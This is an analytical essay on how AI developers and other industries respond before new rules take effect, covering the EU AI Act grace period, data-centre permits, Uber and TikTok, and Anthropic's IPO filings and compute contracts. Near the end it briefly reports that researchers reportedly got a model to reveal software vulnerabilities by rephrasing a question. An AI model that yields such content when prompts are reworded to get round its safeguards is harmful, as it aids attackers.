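The value of the two-year grace period depends on what counts as the same model. The European Commission's (2025) guidelines on general-purpose models define this broadly. A model's life begins with the large pretraining run that builds its general capabilities, and anything the same provider then does to it, before or after release, is treated as part of the same model.

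A developer could have released a model in July 2025, improved it with a year of reinforcement learning and sold the result in 2026 under a new name, all within the grace period. The European Commission confirms that the grace period may still cover a release "happening now", and adds that determining whether a release is a new model may require unpublished technical details.

Under the Commission's reading, the original developer can modify its existing model as much as it likes and keep the longer deadline. This was more generous than some had assumed. OpenAI's *A Primer on the EU AI Act* described the longer deadline as one for existing general-purpose systems that had not undergone a "substantial modification".

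Companies that modify another developer's older model got less protection than the original developer. A month before the cut-off, Simmons & Simmons' *Modified GPAI Models, EU AI Act* (2025) argued that the grace period should cover every modified version of an older model, whoever made it. The law firm thought it would be farcical if a minor tweak attracted duties that the whole original model escaped. It also pointed out that a company can hardly document its changes to a model when nobody has documented the original. The Commission partly met this concern by treating an outside company as the provider of a modified model only if it changes the model significantly. The indicative test is whether the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) stresses that this test never applies to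 the original developer. An outside company that significantly changes an older model after the cut-off probably loses the grace period. Clifford Chance's *GPAI Guidelines Insights* (2025) says the rules seem to apply to such a company, although only for the modified model.

If an older model was trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, an outside company would cross the threshold at 10²⁵ operations of further training. The original developer could use ten times as much and keep its extra time to comply.

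The Commission's definition treats later versions built on the same base model as the same model, which gives a developer a reason to keep building on an old base model when it might otherwise have pretrained a new one. It also made early action easy. A developer with an unfinished but promising base model in July 2025 could have put a weak preview on the EU market, which would have secured two more years to comply for all the stronger versions that followed. Relying on this carried some risk, because the Commission describes its definition as the best it can do "for now", and its guidelines do not bind the courts.

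A developer that frequently pretrains new models gains little from a grace period for models released before a cut-off. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) declares that the company did not make GPT-5.2 by modifying or fine-tuning an earlier model, and gives 11 December 2025 as the date it reached the EU market. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) makes the same declaration for a model that reached the market on 23 April 2026, 133 days later. If those declarations are accurate, neither model can benefit from the 2025 cut-off. At that pace, a model released the day before a cut-off would be the company's newest for less than a fifth of a two-year grace period.

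The company also has to comply for the successor, and much of that work covers the older model as well. The Commission lets a provider write one copyright policy for all its models and reuse some of its safeguards against systemic risk. The grace period mainly saves the evaluation and paperwork specific to the old model, which would cost at most about €1.4m on The Future Society's estimate for a very large model.

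### A year without enforcement

Models released after the cut-off also had some practical protection, because the Commission could not enforce the duties until August 2026. *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (December 2025), an opinion piece by Open Future, which campaigns for open access to knowledge, complained that OpenAI, Google and Mistral had all released new models without the required summaries of training data. It suggested that one plausible reason was to buy time until enforcement began.

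OpenAI's dates fit that explanation. The first version of its summary for GPT-5.2 is dated 30 July 2026, more than seven months after the model went on sale and days before enforcement started. The first version for GPT-5.5 is dated 29 July. Companies may also have needed time to work out how to fill in a new template, but that would not explain why both summaries appeared in the same week.

Uncertainty about what counts as one model makes enforcement harder still. The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reports a search for these documents in the first week of enforcement, excluding models with a 2027 deadline. The researchers often could not tell which models a summary covered. Google had published a single document for a broad family of models, while Anthropic and Mistral had published separate ones for related models.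 OpenAI had a summary for GPT 5.6 Luna but none for GPT 5.6 Sol. If Luna is the base of Sol, one summary might be enough, but outsiders cannot check whether it is, so the count of 20 missing summaries is provisional.

Private parties can also act when a regulator does not. Simmons & Simmons warned that companies could face private lawsuits over non-compliant models from August 2025, a year before the Commission could fine anyone.

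### Data centres that already have permits

Acting early can give a data centre longer-lasting legal protection, because the building stays in use for decades. An American town that adopts a moratorium on data centres usually stops accepting or approving new applications for a set period. Whether a project already under way can continue depends on the wording of the moratorium and on the state's "vested rights" law, which determines when a builder acquires a right to finish under the old rules.

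In most states, a builder is protected from later rule changes only after getting a valid permit and doing substantial work or spending substantial money in good faith. Some states protect builders earlier. Washington State generally applies the rules in force when a builder submits a complete building permit application, and Texas likewise applies those in force on the date of the first permit application.

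California is strict about when early work exempts a builder from a new rule. In *Avco Community Developers v. South Coast Regional Commission* (1976), a company had spent more than $2m on roads, drains and grading for a housing development but did not yet have building permits when a new coastal permit requirement took effect. The California Supreme Court held that this spending did not give the company a vested right, so it needed the new permit.

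A company that expects a moratorium should hurry a different step depending on the state. In Texas it would file its application, while in California it would get the building permit and start construction. An application costs a tiny fraction of what a data centre does, so where filing is enough to protect a site, a company can file long before it decides whether to build there. A surge of applications before a vote on a moratorium is therefore weak evidence that companies will build more.

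The protection is incomplete. Under the model building code that most American towns use, a permit lapses if work does not begin within 180 days. Companies build large campuses in phases, and the later buildings may need their own permits, which a moratorium can block. A building permit also does not guarantee a grid connection or permission to run backup generators, and it does not determine which models the company may train there.

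### Users as protection against a ban

Economists call the people and products that already depend on a technology its installed base. In *Installed Base and Compatibility* (1986), Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner model its effects when people arrive over time and choose between an old technology and a new one that does not work with it. Each person benefits more when others make the same choice, as with telephones or file formats.

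The first people to adopt a new technology have few others to connect with, while later adopters benefit from the earlier switch. Newcomers may therefore keep choosing the old technology even when people would be better off if everyone switched. Farrell and Saloner call this excess inertia. Newcomers can also switch too readily and leave existing users stranded on the old technology. The timing of a product announcement can decide the outcome, because a company that announces a product before it is ready can persuade some customers to wait, so the old technology stops gaining users.

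This model does not include a government, so applying it to regulation requires assuming that a ban forces everyone to switch at once and that people who would lose a lot by switching will complain to politicians. An expected rule might also work like an early product announcement, if cautious customers put off adopting a product that could soon become illegal.

In *Regulatory Entrepreneurship* (2017), the legal scholars Elizabeth Pollman and Jordan Barry describe companies, such as Uber and Airbnb, for which changing the law is a significant part of the business plan. Such a company operates in a legal grey area, tries to grow "too big to ban" before officials act, and mobilises its users when they do. Pollman and Barry argue that this strategy works best for well-funded companies that have mass appeal, can grow quickly, and challenge state or local laws through politics rather than in court.

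Frontier developers have money and mass appeal. But most of the rules that worry them come from large states such as California, from Congress or from the EU, and few of their products need a change in the law to be legal.

### Uber, TikTok and GPT-4o

Uber is the standard example, and its record is mixed. In July 2015 New York's mayor proposed limiting the growth of companies like Uber. Uber added a feature to its app that showed riders the long waits it predicted if growth were limited, and urged them to write to City Hall. The city shelved the proposal within days. Three years later the city council stopped issuing most new licences for such vehicles, but Uber and its rivals had used the delay to expand. The number of for-hire vehicles in New York had grown from about 63,000 to more than 100,000, and those already licensed could stay.

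Elsewhere, popularity helped less. Voters in Austin, Texas, rejected looser rules for Uber and Lyft in May 2016, even though the companies spent more than $8m on the campaign. Both left the city and came back a year later, after the state legislature overrode the city's rules. When London's transport authority refused to renew Uber's licence in 2017, more than 800,000 people signed a petition, but the authority did not reverse its decision. Uber kept operating because the law allowed it to during its appeal, and a court granted it a short licence in 2018 after it changed its practices. In France, Uber suspended its service that used unlicensed drivers in July 2015, days after police detained two of its executives.

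In March 2024 TikTok prompted its American users, about 170 million by the company's count, to phone Congress about a bill that would force its Chinese owner, ByteDance, to sell the app. Calls flooded congressional offices, and a House committee approved the bill the same day by 50 votes to 0. Some members took the campaign as proof of the influence they feared. The bill became law in April 2024, and the Supreme Court upheld it two days before the sale deadline of 19 January 2025.

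President Trump then ordered the Justice Department not to enforce the law, and extended the order several times until ByteDance handed control of TikTok's American business to a joint venture in January 2026. TikTok's users probably helped bring about that year's delay, since Trump credited the app with winning him young voters. But he was also negotiating with China over trade, and it is hard to say how much each reason mattered.

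Political protection also fell short of an exemption during the year of non-enforcement. The statute set penalties for app stores of up to $5,000 per user, or $850bn for TikTok's 170 million users. Apple and Google kept TikTok out of their American stores for almost four weeks, until the Justice Department assured them in writing that they would not be liable. A frontier developer relying on a president's forbearance would have to reassure its cloud providers and business customers in the same way.

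The dispute over OpenAI's GPT-4o model involved no government. On 7 August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Users protested at once, and some wrote that they had lost a friend. Within about a day the company promised to bring the model back for paying subscribers. A single model can evidently have users who will organise to keep it. However, OpenAI gave up little by restoring it, whereas a legislature that repealed a ban would be giving up a policy. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT again in February 2026, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Given the size of ChatGPT, that was probably still some hundreds of thousands of people, but they could not prevent the second removal.

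### Why AI models are harder to protect this way

Most people are attached to the service rather than the model behind it, so a rule that removed one version of ChatGPT but allowed the next would inconvenience few of them for long. A developer with a popular service may therefore keep its political protection when it replaces the model, whereas legal protection for a base model ends when the developer retires that model. For the same reason, rushing to release a particular model before a cut-off date adds little political protection.

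Chatbots also lack much of what made Uber and TikTok hard to replace. A TikTok creator cannot take an audience to another app, and a taxi app is useless without drivers. Someone who uses a chatbot to draft letters can switch to a competitor in minutes and lose only saved conversations and habits. Switching is harder for companies that have built products on a model, because they have to test everything again. There are fewer of these companies than consumers, but a legislator may listen more closely to a hospital or a bank.

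Growth can also bring a company under stricter rules. The law aimed at TikTok named the app, and otherwise covered only foreign-controlled apps with more than a million monthly users. The EU's Digital Services Act imposes its heaviest duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly EU users. Under the AI Act, the Commission can classify a model as posing systemic risk partly because of its reach, and presumes a high market impact once 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access. The Digital Omnibus also put AI systems that qualify as very large platforms or search engines under the direct supervision of the Commission's AI Office, which can impose periodic penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover.

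If a product brings each user a benefit of $100 a year but causes $120 of harm to other people for each user, banning it is worthwhile however many users it has, because benefit and harm grow together. Growth protects the company only if the users are better organised than the people harmed, and that can change when the harm becomes visible. California adopted a law on companion chatbots in October 2025, after parents had blamed such products for their children's suicides.

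Italy's data protection authority issued an order against ChatGPT in March 2023, when the service was four months old and already one of the fastest-growing consumer products in history. OpenAI blocked Italian users, and Italy's deputy prime minister called the order excessive. As in London, the company regained its market by making concessions. The authority lifted the order four weeks later, once OpenAI had published more about how it used personal data and had given people a way to object.

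## Have firms elsewhere rushed to act before new rules?

Frontier AI developers are too few to provide good statistics on how they react to expected rules. Other industries offer better data because researchers can compare hundreds of landowners or power plants that faced the same expected rule to different degrees. Some owners rushed to act before the rule took effect, while others prepared for it or tried to prevent it by showing restraint.

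### Felling pines before the woodpeckers arrive

The red-cockaded woodpecker lives in mature pine forests in the American South. The Endangered Species Act bars landowners from damaging its habitat once a colony has moved in. Federal guidelines from 1985 required owners to keep 60 to 300 acres of pine for each colony, which could mean giving up timber worth $30,000 to $200,000. Before any woodpeckers moved in, an owner could legally cut down the whole forest.

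Lueck and Michael (2003), in *Preemptive Habitat Destruction under the Endangered Species Act*, model this choice. Cutting early costs the owner C, because the trees have not reached their most profitable age. If the owner waits, there is a probability γ that woodpeckers settle and a probability δ that officials detect them. The land then yields only A, perhaps from raking pine straw, instead of the timber value B. The owner therefore cuts early if

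γ × δ × (B − A) > C

This is much the same comparison as in the release example, with the expected saving on the left and the cost of hurrying on the right.

To test the model, Lueck and Michael used government surveys of 1,199 private forest plots in North Carolina, first visited in 1984–85 and again in 1989–90. They counted the woodpecker colonies within 5, 10 and 15 miles of each plot and controlled for the trees' age, species and value, as well as site quality and type of owner. For a 50-year-old stand with no colonies within 15 miles, the estimated chance that the owner would cut it between the surveys was 44.1%. With 171 colonies, the average in the counties with the most woodpeckers, it was 50.9%. Owners near many colonies also cut their trees about three years younger on average. This probably reflects a few owners who changed their plans drastically, since the average would fall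 by three years if one owner in ten cut at 40 years instead of 70.

Early cutting removed a modest amount of forest, an estimated 5,090 to 15,144 acres over the period, or at most 1.6% of the suitable private pine forest in the southern part of the state's coastal plain. The lost forest could have housed 25 to 76 woodpecker colonies. The law also stopped owners from cutting forest where woodpeckers already lived, and Lueck and Michael could not determine whether this protected more habitat than early cutting destroyed.

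The statistical evidence is suggestive but not overwhelming. The number of colonies within five miles had no significant effect, possibly because some of those plots were already under restrictions. Some of the 15-mile estimates are significant at the 5% level only in a one-sided test. Woodpeckers are also concentrated in the Sandhills, and the estimates do not control for region, so another local reason for cutting could produce the same pattern. However, Zhang also found in *Endangered Species and Timber Harvesting* that owners near known or suspected woodpecker habitat were more likely to cut, and to clear whole stands when they did.

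The rush seems to have faded when the expected cost fell. In 1992, federal officials roughly halved the acreage of old pine they required owners to keep, and from 1995 they promised no further restrictions to owners who protected their existing woodpeckers. *Forest Management under the Endangered Species Act*, a draft paper by Lueck and Michael (2004), reports little evidence of early cutting in data from the 1990s.

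Restrictions under the woodpecker rule began whenever the birds arrived, not on a fixed date. Landowners can act much faster when they expect a deadline. In spring 1999, after North Carolina proposed stricter rules on draining wetlands, owners drained 15 to 20 times the usual annual amount within a few months, according to a newspaper report that Lueck and Michael cite. *Woodpecker Massacre* (2006), an article in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, describes a similar rush in Boiling Spring Lakes, where residents felled mature pines after learning that officials were mapping woodpecker habitat.

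### Exemptions that kept old power plants running

The American Clean Air Act exempted existing coal plants from its strictest limits on sulphur dioxide. From 1977 a new or substantially modified plant needed a permit under a process called New Source Review and, in effect, had to install a scrubber, which removes sulphur dioxide from exhaust gas. *Still your grandfather's boiler* (Bialek, Gregory and colleagues, 2022) cites an official estimate of $25m to $150m for a scrubber on a 100-megawatt boiler. It also reports that permits for new coal boilers took 496 days on average between 2002 and 2014.

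Legislators expected the exempt plants to retire after about 30 years, but more than 40% of the coal boilers active in 1977 were still operating in 2018. In the published version of their study, Bialek-Gregory and colleagues (2025) compared exempt boilers with boilers subject to the review and estimated that the exemption cut the probability of retirement in a given year by 2.4 percentage points, or 60%. This implies a fall from about 4% to 1.6%. If those rates stayed constant, a boiler's average remaining life would rise from 25 years to about 62. Exempt boilers also ran about 1,150 more hours a year.

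Exempt boilers are older than the others, so it is hard to separate the effects of age and exemption completely, although it helps that the rules also differ by boiler size and use. The cost to society is much less certain than the effect on retirement. The 2022 version put the damage at $65bn for 1998, while the 2025 version gives a conservative estimate of up to $2.5bn a year.

Stavins (2005), in *The Effects of Vintage-Differentiated Environmental Regulation*, explains that owners keep exempt plants because they would lose the exemption by scrapping them. Scrubbers also cost money to run, so power companies had a reason to use old plants more and new ones less. One study in Stavins's review found that regulation raised the average age of power plants by more than 22% between 1969 and 1983, but mostly found no significant effect of age on emissions.

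Strict standards for new cars in 1981 temporarily raised carbon monoxide emissions. They reduced sales by 2% to 5% over five years because people kept their old cars longer. For the first four years, emissions were about 1% higher than they would have been without the standards. Two years later, enough old cars were off the road for emissions to be lower than without them.

Lawmakers must also decide how much an owner may change an exempt plant. Nash and Revesz (2007), in *Grandfathering and Environmental Regulation*, argue that owners have more reason to keep old plants if they can modernise them without meeting the new standards. But strict limits on changes can discourage useful repairs. *Enforcement of Vintage Differentiated Regulations*, a study of coal plants, found some evidence that the risk of losing the exemption reduced capital spending. The AI Act's exemption for high-risk systems,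 which ends with a significant design change, creates the same dilemma.

These studies measure behaviour after the cut-off date. They show how valuable an exemption can be, but not that power companies hurried to build dirty plants ahead of the law.

### Power companies that prepared for the law

Many power companies seem to have prepared for new rules. In *Impacts of the Clean Air Act on the Power Sector from 1938-1994*, Clay, Jha and colleagues (2021) collected data on almost every fossil-fuel power plant in the United States. The 1970 Clean Air Act led regulators to put more pressure on plants in counties that failed national air-quality standards, so the researchers compared these plants with plants elsewhere.

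In the failing counties, output and productivity fell at plants that had opened before 1963, but the effects were small and statistically insignificant at plants that opened between 1963 and 1971. Congress had passed an earlier Clean Air Act in 1963, which gave the federal government little power but signalled that more regulation was coming. Reports from the period describe companies adding taller chimneys and equipment to catch soot. Companies also became less likely to build in counties with air-pollution monitors, so they may have been trying to avoid measurement as well as reduce pollution.

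The reports on plant design support the explanation that newer plants fared better under the 1970 law because companies had been preparing for it, though there might have been unrelated technical reasons. Companies had good reason to prepare because a plant typically ran for 40 years and nobody could predict the law's date or details, so they could not count on an exemption. State regulators also generally let them recover their costs from customers, a guarantee that frontier developers do not have.

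Clay and colleagues also found that the estimated effect of the 1970 law shrank when they left out the early years of data, and was no longer significant if the data began in the mid-1960s. Companies had already adapted by then. A study of AI laws that compared behaviour just before and just after the laws applied could miss much of their effect for the same reason.

### The green paradox

In 2008 the economist Hans-Werner Sinn argued that climate policy could increase pollution before it took effect, a result Sinn called the green paradox. Suppose a mine owner can earn a $50 profit on a tonne of coal by selling it today or $55 by selling it next year. At an interest rate of 10%, the two profits are worth the same today. If an expected rule cuts next year's profit to $45, waiting is worth only $41, so the owner sells now. When many owners do this, coal becomes cheaper and power plants burn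 more of it.

Di Maria, Lange and van der Werf (2014) describe their paper, *Should we be worried about the green paradox?*, as the first empirical test of Sinn's argument. The US Acid Rain Program, signed into law on 15 November 1990, capped sulphur dioxide emissions from 263 of the dirtiest generating units from 1 January 1995. Mine owners had four years to sell coal before demand fell, and the owners of high-sulphur coal had the most to lose. If Sinn's argument applied, coal prices should have fallen during those years, and plants should have burned more coal and switched to types with more sulphur.

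Di Maria and colleagues used data on coal deliveries to power plants to compare plants that faced the 1995 cap with plants already under binding federal limits. Coal prices fell after the announcement. Coal use did not rise significantly overall, though it rose at plants that could buy flexibly. The plants did not switch to dirtier coal, and if anything bought cleaner coal. In states where regulators had to approve compliance plans in advance, companies reduced the sulphur content of their coal.

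The price evidence comes from nationwide changes over time, which makes it hard to rule out other causes such as cheaper rail freight. Mine owners had an incentive to sell coal before the cap took effect, but even if this did lower prices, most plants had little use for the extra coal. They bought most of their coal under contracts that averaged about ten years, and many already ran close to full capacity.

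### Drug makers that held down their prices

Drug companies faced possible price controls while President Clinton's administration was planning health care reform. By one measure, their shares fell by more than 40% relative to the market in the year officials prepared the plan. The companies slowed their price increases, though raising prices before a cap on increases would have let them start from a higher level. Drug prices had been growing at three times the rate of inflation, but by 1993 they were growing at almost exactly the inflation rate, according to The Incidental Economist, a health policy blog.

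Ellison and Wolfram (2006), in *Coordinating on Lower Prices*, tested whether political pressure was the cause. They followed the list prices of 106 top-selling drugs from 1989 to 1996, and the prices buyers actually paid for antibiotics. They treated a company as more vulnerable to regulation if it sold more of its drugs to the elderly or had more time left on its patents, because price controls would cost it more. The more vulnerable companies were more likely to raise their political contributions and to settle on the same percentage price increase in 1993.

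Each company would benefit if the industry avoided price controls, but would rather have its competitors limit their price rises than limit its own. The industry's trade association asked the Justice Department for permission to enforce a joint limit. The department eventually refused, but the companies seem to have coordinated anyway.

Other changes in the drug market could explain part of the general slowdown, so the comparison between companies matters. In an earlier version, *Pharmaceutical Prices and Political Activity*, Ellison and Wolfram found clearer differences between companies in 1992 and 1994 than in 1993, perhaps because most companies had by then pledged to keep price increases below inflation. The restraint probably did not determine the outcome of the reform, which had failed by September 1994 for many reasons. The plan the administration published in September 1993 did not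 include price controls anyway.

Growth in drug research spending also slowed during the debate, and it slowed more than growth in sales. Ellison and Wolfram suggest that companies may have invested less because they saw some chance of price controls on future drugs. A frontier developer that expects a rule might similarly publicly adopt voluntary safety standards while cutting back on projects that the rule could make unprofitable.

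### Buying AI chips before export controls

American export controls on AI chips are the closest comparison, because Chinese developers need the chips to train and run their models. The evidence on whether they bought chips early comes from company disclosures and press reports, not controlled studies. Demand for AI chips was also rising fast in countries that faced no controls, so any increase in Chinese purchases may not have been a response to expected rules.

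Nvidia, the main supplier, first changed its products to fit the rules. The controls of 7 October 2022 covered chips that combined high computing performance with the ability to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia's A100 chip reached exactly 600. By November the company was offering Chinese customers the A800, which had the same computing performance but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes a second. It later did the same with its faster H100 chip, creating the H800.

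Chinese companies then bought as many of these chips as they could, partly because they feared that Washington would restrict them too. In August 2023 the Financial Times reported that Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had ordered about 100,000 A800 chips, worth $1bn, for delivery that year, and another $4bn of Nvidia chips for 2024. On 17 October 2023 the US government dropped the test based on data exchange and extended the controls to the A800 and H800. The new limits were due to take effect after 30 days, but on 23 October the government told Nvidia that they applied to its data-centre chips immediately. Buyers could keep the chips they had received, but Nvidia now needed a licence to deliver the rest.

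Nvidia's next design was the H20. The 2023 rule rates chips by "total processing performance", which is a chip's operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The H20 performs 296 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so it scores 2,368, which is 1.3% below 2,400, one of the rule's thresholds. The H100 scores about 15,800. But the rule did not limit memory speed, and the H20 reads data from its memory faster than the H100 does. This makes it much better for running finished models than one would expect from its score.

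The largest reported rush came in early 2025. The Information, a technology news site, reported in April that Chinese companies had ordered at least $16bn of Nvidia's H20 chips in the first three months of the year. By comparison, Nvidia's total revenue from China was $17.1bn in the whole financial year that ended in January. On 9 April the US government told Nvidia that the H20 needed a licence too. Nvidia had sold $4.6bn of H20 chips in that financial quarter before the requirement took effect. It could not ship another $2.5bn and took a charge of $4.5bn for unsold stock and purchase commitments. In July the government promised to grant licences for the chip.

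Fear of new controls was probably not the only reason for the orders. In January 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek released R1, a cheap and capable model, and many Chinese companies needed chips to run it. Reuters reported in February that this demand had increased H20 orders. The published figures do not show how much of the $16bn came from each cause.

The timetable was clearer for chip-making machines. Dutch licensing rules for some ASML machines took effect in September 2023, but the company could keep shipping them under existing licences until the end of the year. China's share of ASML's machine sales rose from 8% in the first quarter to 24% in the second and 46% in the third. ASML said it was mostly filling orders from 2022 or earlier, but customers still had good reason to want delivery before January.

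### What the rushes had in common

The table compares the cases. A known deadline helped concentrate a rush into a few months, but landowners and chip buyers also acted early without a known deadline.

| Case | Known deadline | What early action secured | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woodpecker habitat, 1980s | No | Land that woodpeckers would not settle | Somewhat earlier cutting |
| Wetlands, 1999 | Stricter rules proposed | Drained land | 15 to 20 times the usual annual drainage within months |
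| Power plants, 1963–71 | No | Nothing certain | Design changes and new locations |
| Coal, 1990–94 | 1 January 1995 | Sales before the cap | Lower prices, little extra use |
| Drug prices, 1993 | No | Possibly a higher starting price | Smaller price rises |
| AI chips, 2023 and 2025 | No | Chips that buyers could keep using | Large orders |

The clearest rushes occurred where early action produced something lasting that the new rule would not take away. Acting quickly also had to be cheap or easy. Commercial timber is usually ready to cut at 30 to 35 years, so owners who felled older pines often lost little money. Coal companies had four years before their deadline, but few of their customers could use more coal.

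Frontier models share some of these conditions. European law sets known dates and gives high-risk systems an exemption that can last for years. However, developers often replace their models within months, whereas an exempt power plant could run for decades. Stavins argues that exemptions distort investment most when equipment has a long natural life, and are most likely to increase pollution when new equipment is much cleaner than old. AI models improve quickly, so an exemption that kept an old one in use could do harm, but that improvement also gives most customers a reason to replace it. The exemption is likely to have the strongest effect on products that customers rarely update, such as a screening tool inside a hospital's or employer's software.

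Chips and data centres fit the pattern better than models do, because they stay useful for years and a company can use them for any model the law allows. Frontier developers, like the drug makers, are few and closely watched, so a rush to release models before a deadline could persuade legislators to tighten the rule or set an earlier date. The North Carolina landowners did not have to worry about this, because hardly anyone would notice if one of them cut down a stand of pines.

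## What do developers' filings and spending show about the rules they expect?

Frontier developers rarely publish their forecasts of future law. But companies that sell shares to the public must tell investors about the risks they face, and American law also requires them to disclose their large contracts and lobbying costs. Lawsuits occasionally reveal internal messages. These records show what developers worry about and how much money they commit despite those worries.

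### Anthropic's warnings to investors

Anthropic published its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October. An American company must file this document with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) before it first sells shares to the public. About 94 of the filing's roughly 300 pages describe risks, according to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026).

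Several of the risks Anthropic describes to investors are rules it expects. The company says that it has campaigned for AI regulation and will continue to, although the measures it favours could "affect how and when we develop or release new models". *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* (Lansing, 2026) quotes that passage and another in which the company complains that regulators have used its safety disclosures as grounds for closer scrutiny, and that less open competitors might avoid such scrutiny.

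Anthropic also warns that stricter rules in the United States and other Western countries could let competitors elsewhere develop and sell products faster. Zhou (2026) summarises this warning and those on export controls in *The China Clause*. American controls may cover Anthropic's models as well as the chips it buys, and people of some nationalities may need a licence to use certain technology even inside the United States. Anthropic admits that its compliance measures have sometimes failed and that it has reported breaches to the government.

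Anthropic's IPO filing is unusually specific about the political retaliation the company could face, listing investigations, selective enforcement, worse treatment in government contracts and visa trouble for its staff (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety*). The company had reason to include these warnings, because in October 2025 the White House's AI adviser, David Sacks, accused it of "regulatory capture", meaning that it was using regulation for its own advantage (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Four months later President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products.

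None of the warnings about future law that reporters and analysts have quoted includes a probability or an estimated cost. An investor could use the warnings to identify which rules to consider, but would have to guess every number needed to price those rules by the method used for the release example.

Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) revised the company's filing a week later. In a new passage, the company disclosed that it might "imminently meet" its own threshold for AI-accelerated research, which brings extra safety requirements. Such revisions are often more informative than the original text because someone had a reason to make them at that time.

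### Why companies warn about almost everything

American law makes a company liable to investors if its registration statement contains a material falsehood or leaves out a material fact. Investors do not have to prove that the company meant to mislead them. A 1995 statute protects many corporate forecasts from lawsuits if the company attaches meaningful warnings, but not those made in initial public offerings.

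Lawyers who draft filings have good reason to list every risk they can think of, because an unnecessary warning costs a company almost nothing, while a missing one could cost it billions. A developer that saw a 1% chance of a licensing law could therefore publish the same sentence about it as one that saw a 60% chance. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Warns Government Attitudes May Hurt Customer Ties, IPO Prospectus Shows* (2026) notes that companies, especially government contractors, routinely warn about changes in policy.

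Risk factors carry some information. John Campbell and colleagues found in a 2014 study of American annual reports that companies facing greater risks wrote more about them, and that investors took the disclosures into account. A published warning also shows that the company had thought of the risk by that date. Statements about the past are stronger evidence, because courts have allowed investors to sue companies that described something as a mere possibility when it had already happened. Anthropic's statement that regulators have used its disclosures against it therefore deserves more weight than its predictions.

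A company selling shares also has a reason to sound safe. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, argues that Anthropic played down both the danger of its technology and its willingness to bear real costs for safety. Companies choose which risks to stress, too. Gizmodo found that SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, warned investors about a backlash against offensive images from its chatbot, but apparently not about opposition to AI in general.

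The older technology companies write about AI law in more general terms. Alphabet, Google's parent company, warns in its annual report for 2024 that problems with its AI could lead to legal action under new AI legislation and existing privacy and copyright law. Microsoft gives a similar warning in its report for the year to June 2025. Meta warns in its report for 2024 that changes in the law could limit its ability to develop and use AI. The companies name kinds of law in these passages but do not estimate how likely they are or how much they would cost.

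Filings can be more precise when a rule is close and expensive. In April 2025 the European Commission found that Meta's choice between paying a subscription and accepting personalised advertising broke the Digital Markets Act. Meta told investors that the changes it expected to make could significantly reduce its European revenue as early as the third quarter. The region supplied about 16% of its revenue, so investors had a date and an upper limit on the loss. If Meta had expected an AI law to cost as much within months, it would probably have had to be about as specific. The three companies' vague wording about AI rules is therefore weak evidence that they expected no AI law that was both near and very expensive.

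### Computing contracts worth $900.9bn

Anthropic's contracts are far more precise than its warnings. EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that the company's amendment of 10 November put its purchase and lease commitments at $900.9bn, mostly for computing. Of this, $70.7bn is due in the 12 months after September 2026 and $451.6bn before the end of 2030. Almost all of the rest is due between 2031 and 2045.

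Sean (2026) calculates in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* that Anthropic must pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $276.2bn for computing capacity, whether or not it uses it. Anthropic's customers, however, can leave at any time, as Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. A rule that stopped sales would therefore cut Anthropic's revenue immediately and leave most of its bills unchanged.

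These contracts make it more expensive to wait for legal clarity. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter was $17.0bn, or $67.8bn at an annual rate, slightly less than the bill for the following 12 months. A three-month pause in training would waste less than a quarter of that bill, because the company could use most of the chips to serve customers or run smaller experiments. But it could not recover what it spent on idle chips.

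A developer with contracts like Anthropic's must pay for much of its computing even if it doesn't use it, so it saves little by waiting and will rarely postpone a training run just to see how a vote turns out.

The contracts are also evidence about what Anthropic expects. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) quotes the company as reporting that computing costs it significantly more on short-term contracts than on multi-year ones. A developer that thought a ban on frontier AI was likely would have a reason to pay more for that flexibility. Anthropic made long commitments instead, so it probably does not consider such a ban likely in the next few years.

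This inference has limits, because chips were scarce and a supplier might have refused a shorter contract. Anthropic can also use the chips for any legal model, so it could have signed these contracts while expecting strict testing rules or even licences. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that the company plans its computing purchases around a scenario near the tenth percentile of possible growth. That caution would also help if a costly new rule took effect, but Amodei gave uncertain demand as the reason for it.

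### Nineteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had submitted a confidential draft prospectus. Eleven days later, it took its two newest models offline.

The Commerce Department used export-control powers to bar foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic suspended access for every customer, probably because it could not quickly tell which users were foreign nationals. Roytburg (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO pitch has a new problem*, recounts press reports that the order came about after Amazon researchers told the White House they could get Fable 5 to reveal software vulnerabilities by rephrasing a question. Amazon is both a large investor in Anthropic and a competitor. Anthropic called the vulnerabilities minor and argued that competing models could find them too. Dozens of security executives signed a letter making a similar case.

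The government later lifted the restrictions, and Anthropic restored both models. Weiss Ratings' *Anthropic’s $2 Trillion IPO Faces a Risk Wall Street Missed* says the suspension lasted 19 days. Fable 5 had been widely available for only three days before the suspension began.

Releasing the models early gave Anthropic no legal protection, because the order applied to products already on the market. Developers who expect more orders like it have little reason to hurry a release and some reason to look for such weaknesses beforehand or show the model to officials first. David Linthicum, a cloud-computing analyst interviewed by Roytburg, expected a "chilling effect" and suggested that OpenAI might hesitate to release its next model. Linthicum also predicted that the government would intervene again within about six weeks of a settlement. But Anthropic's prospectus, filed in late October, described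 another such restriction only as a possibility.

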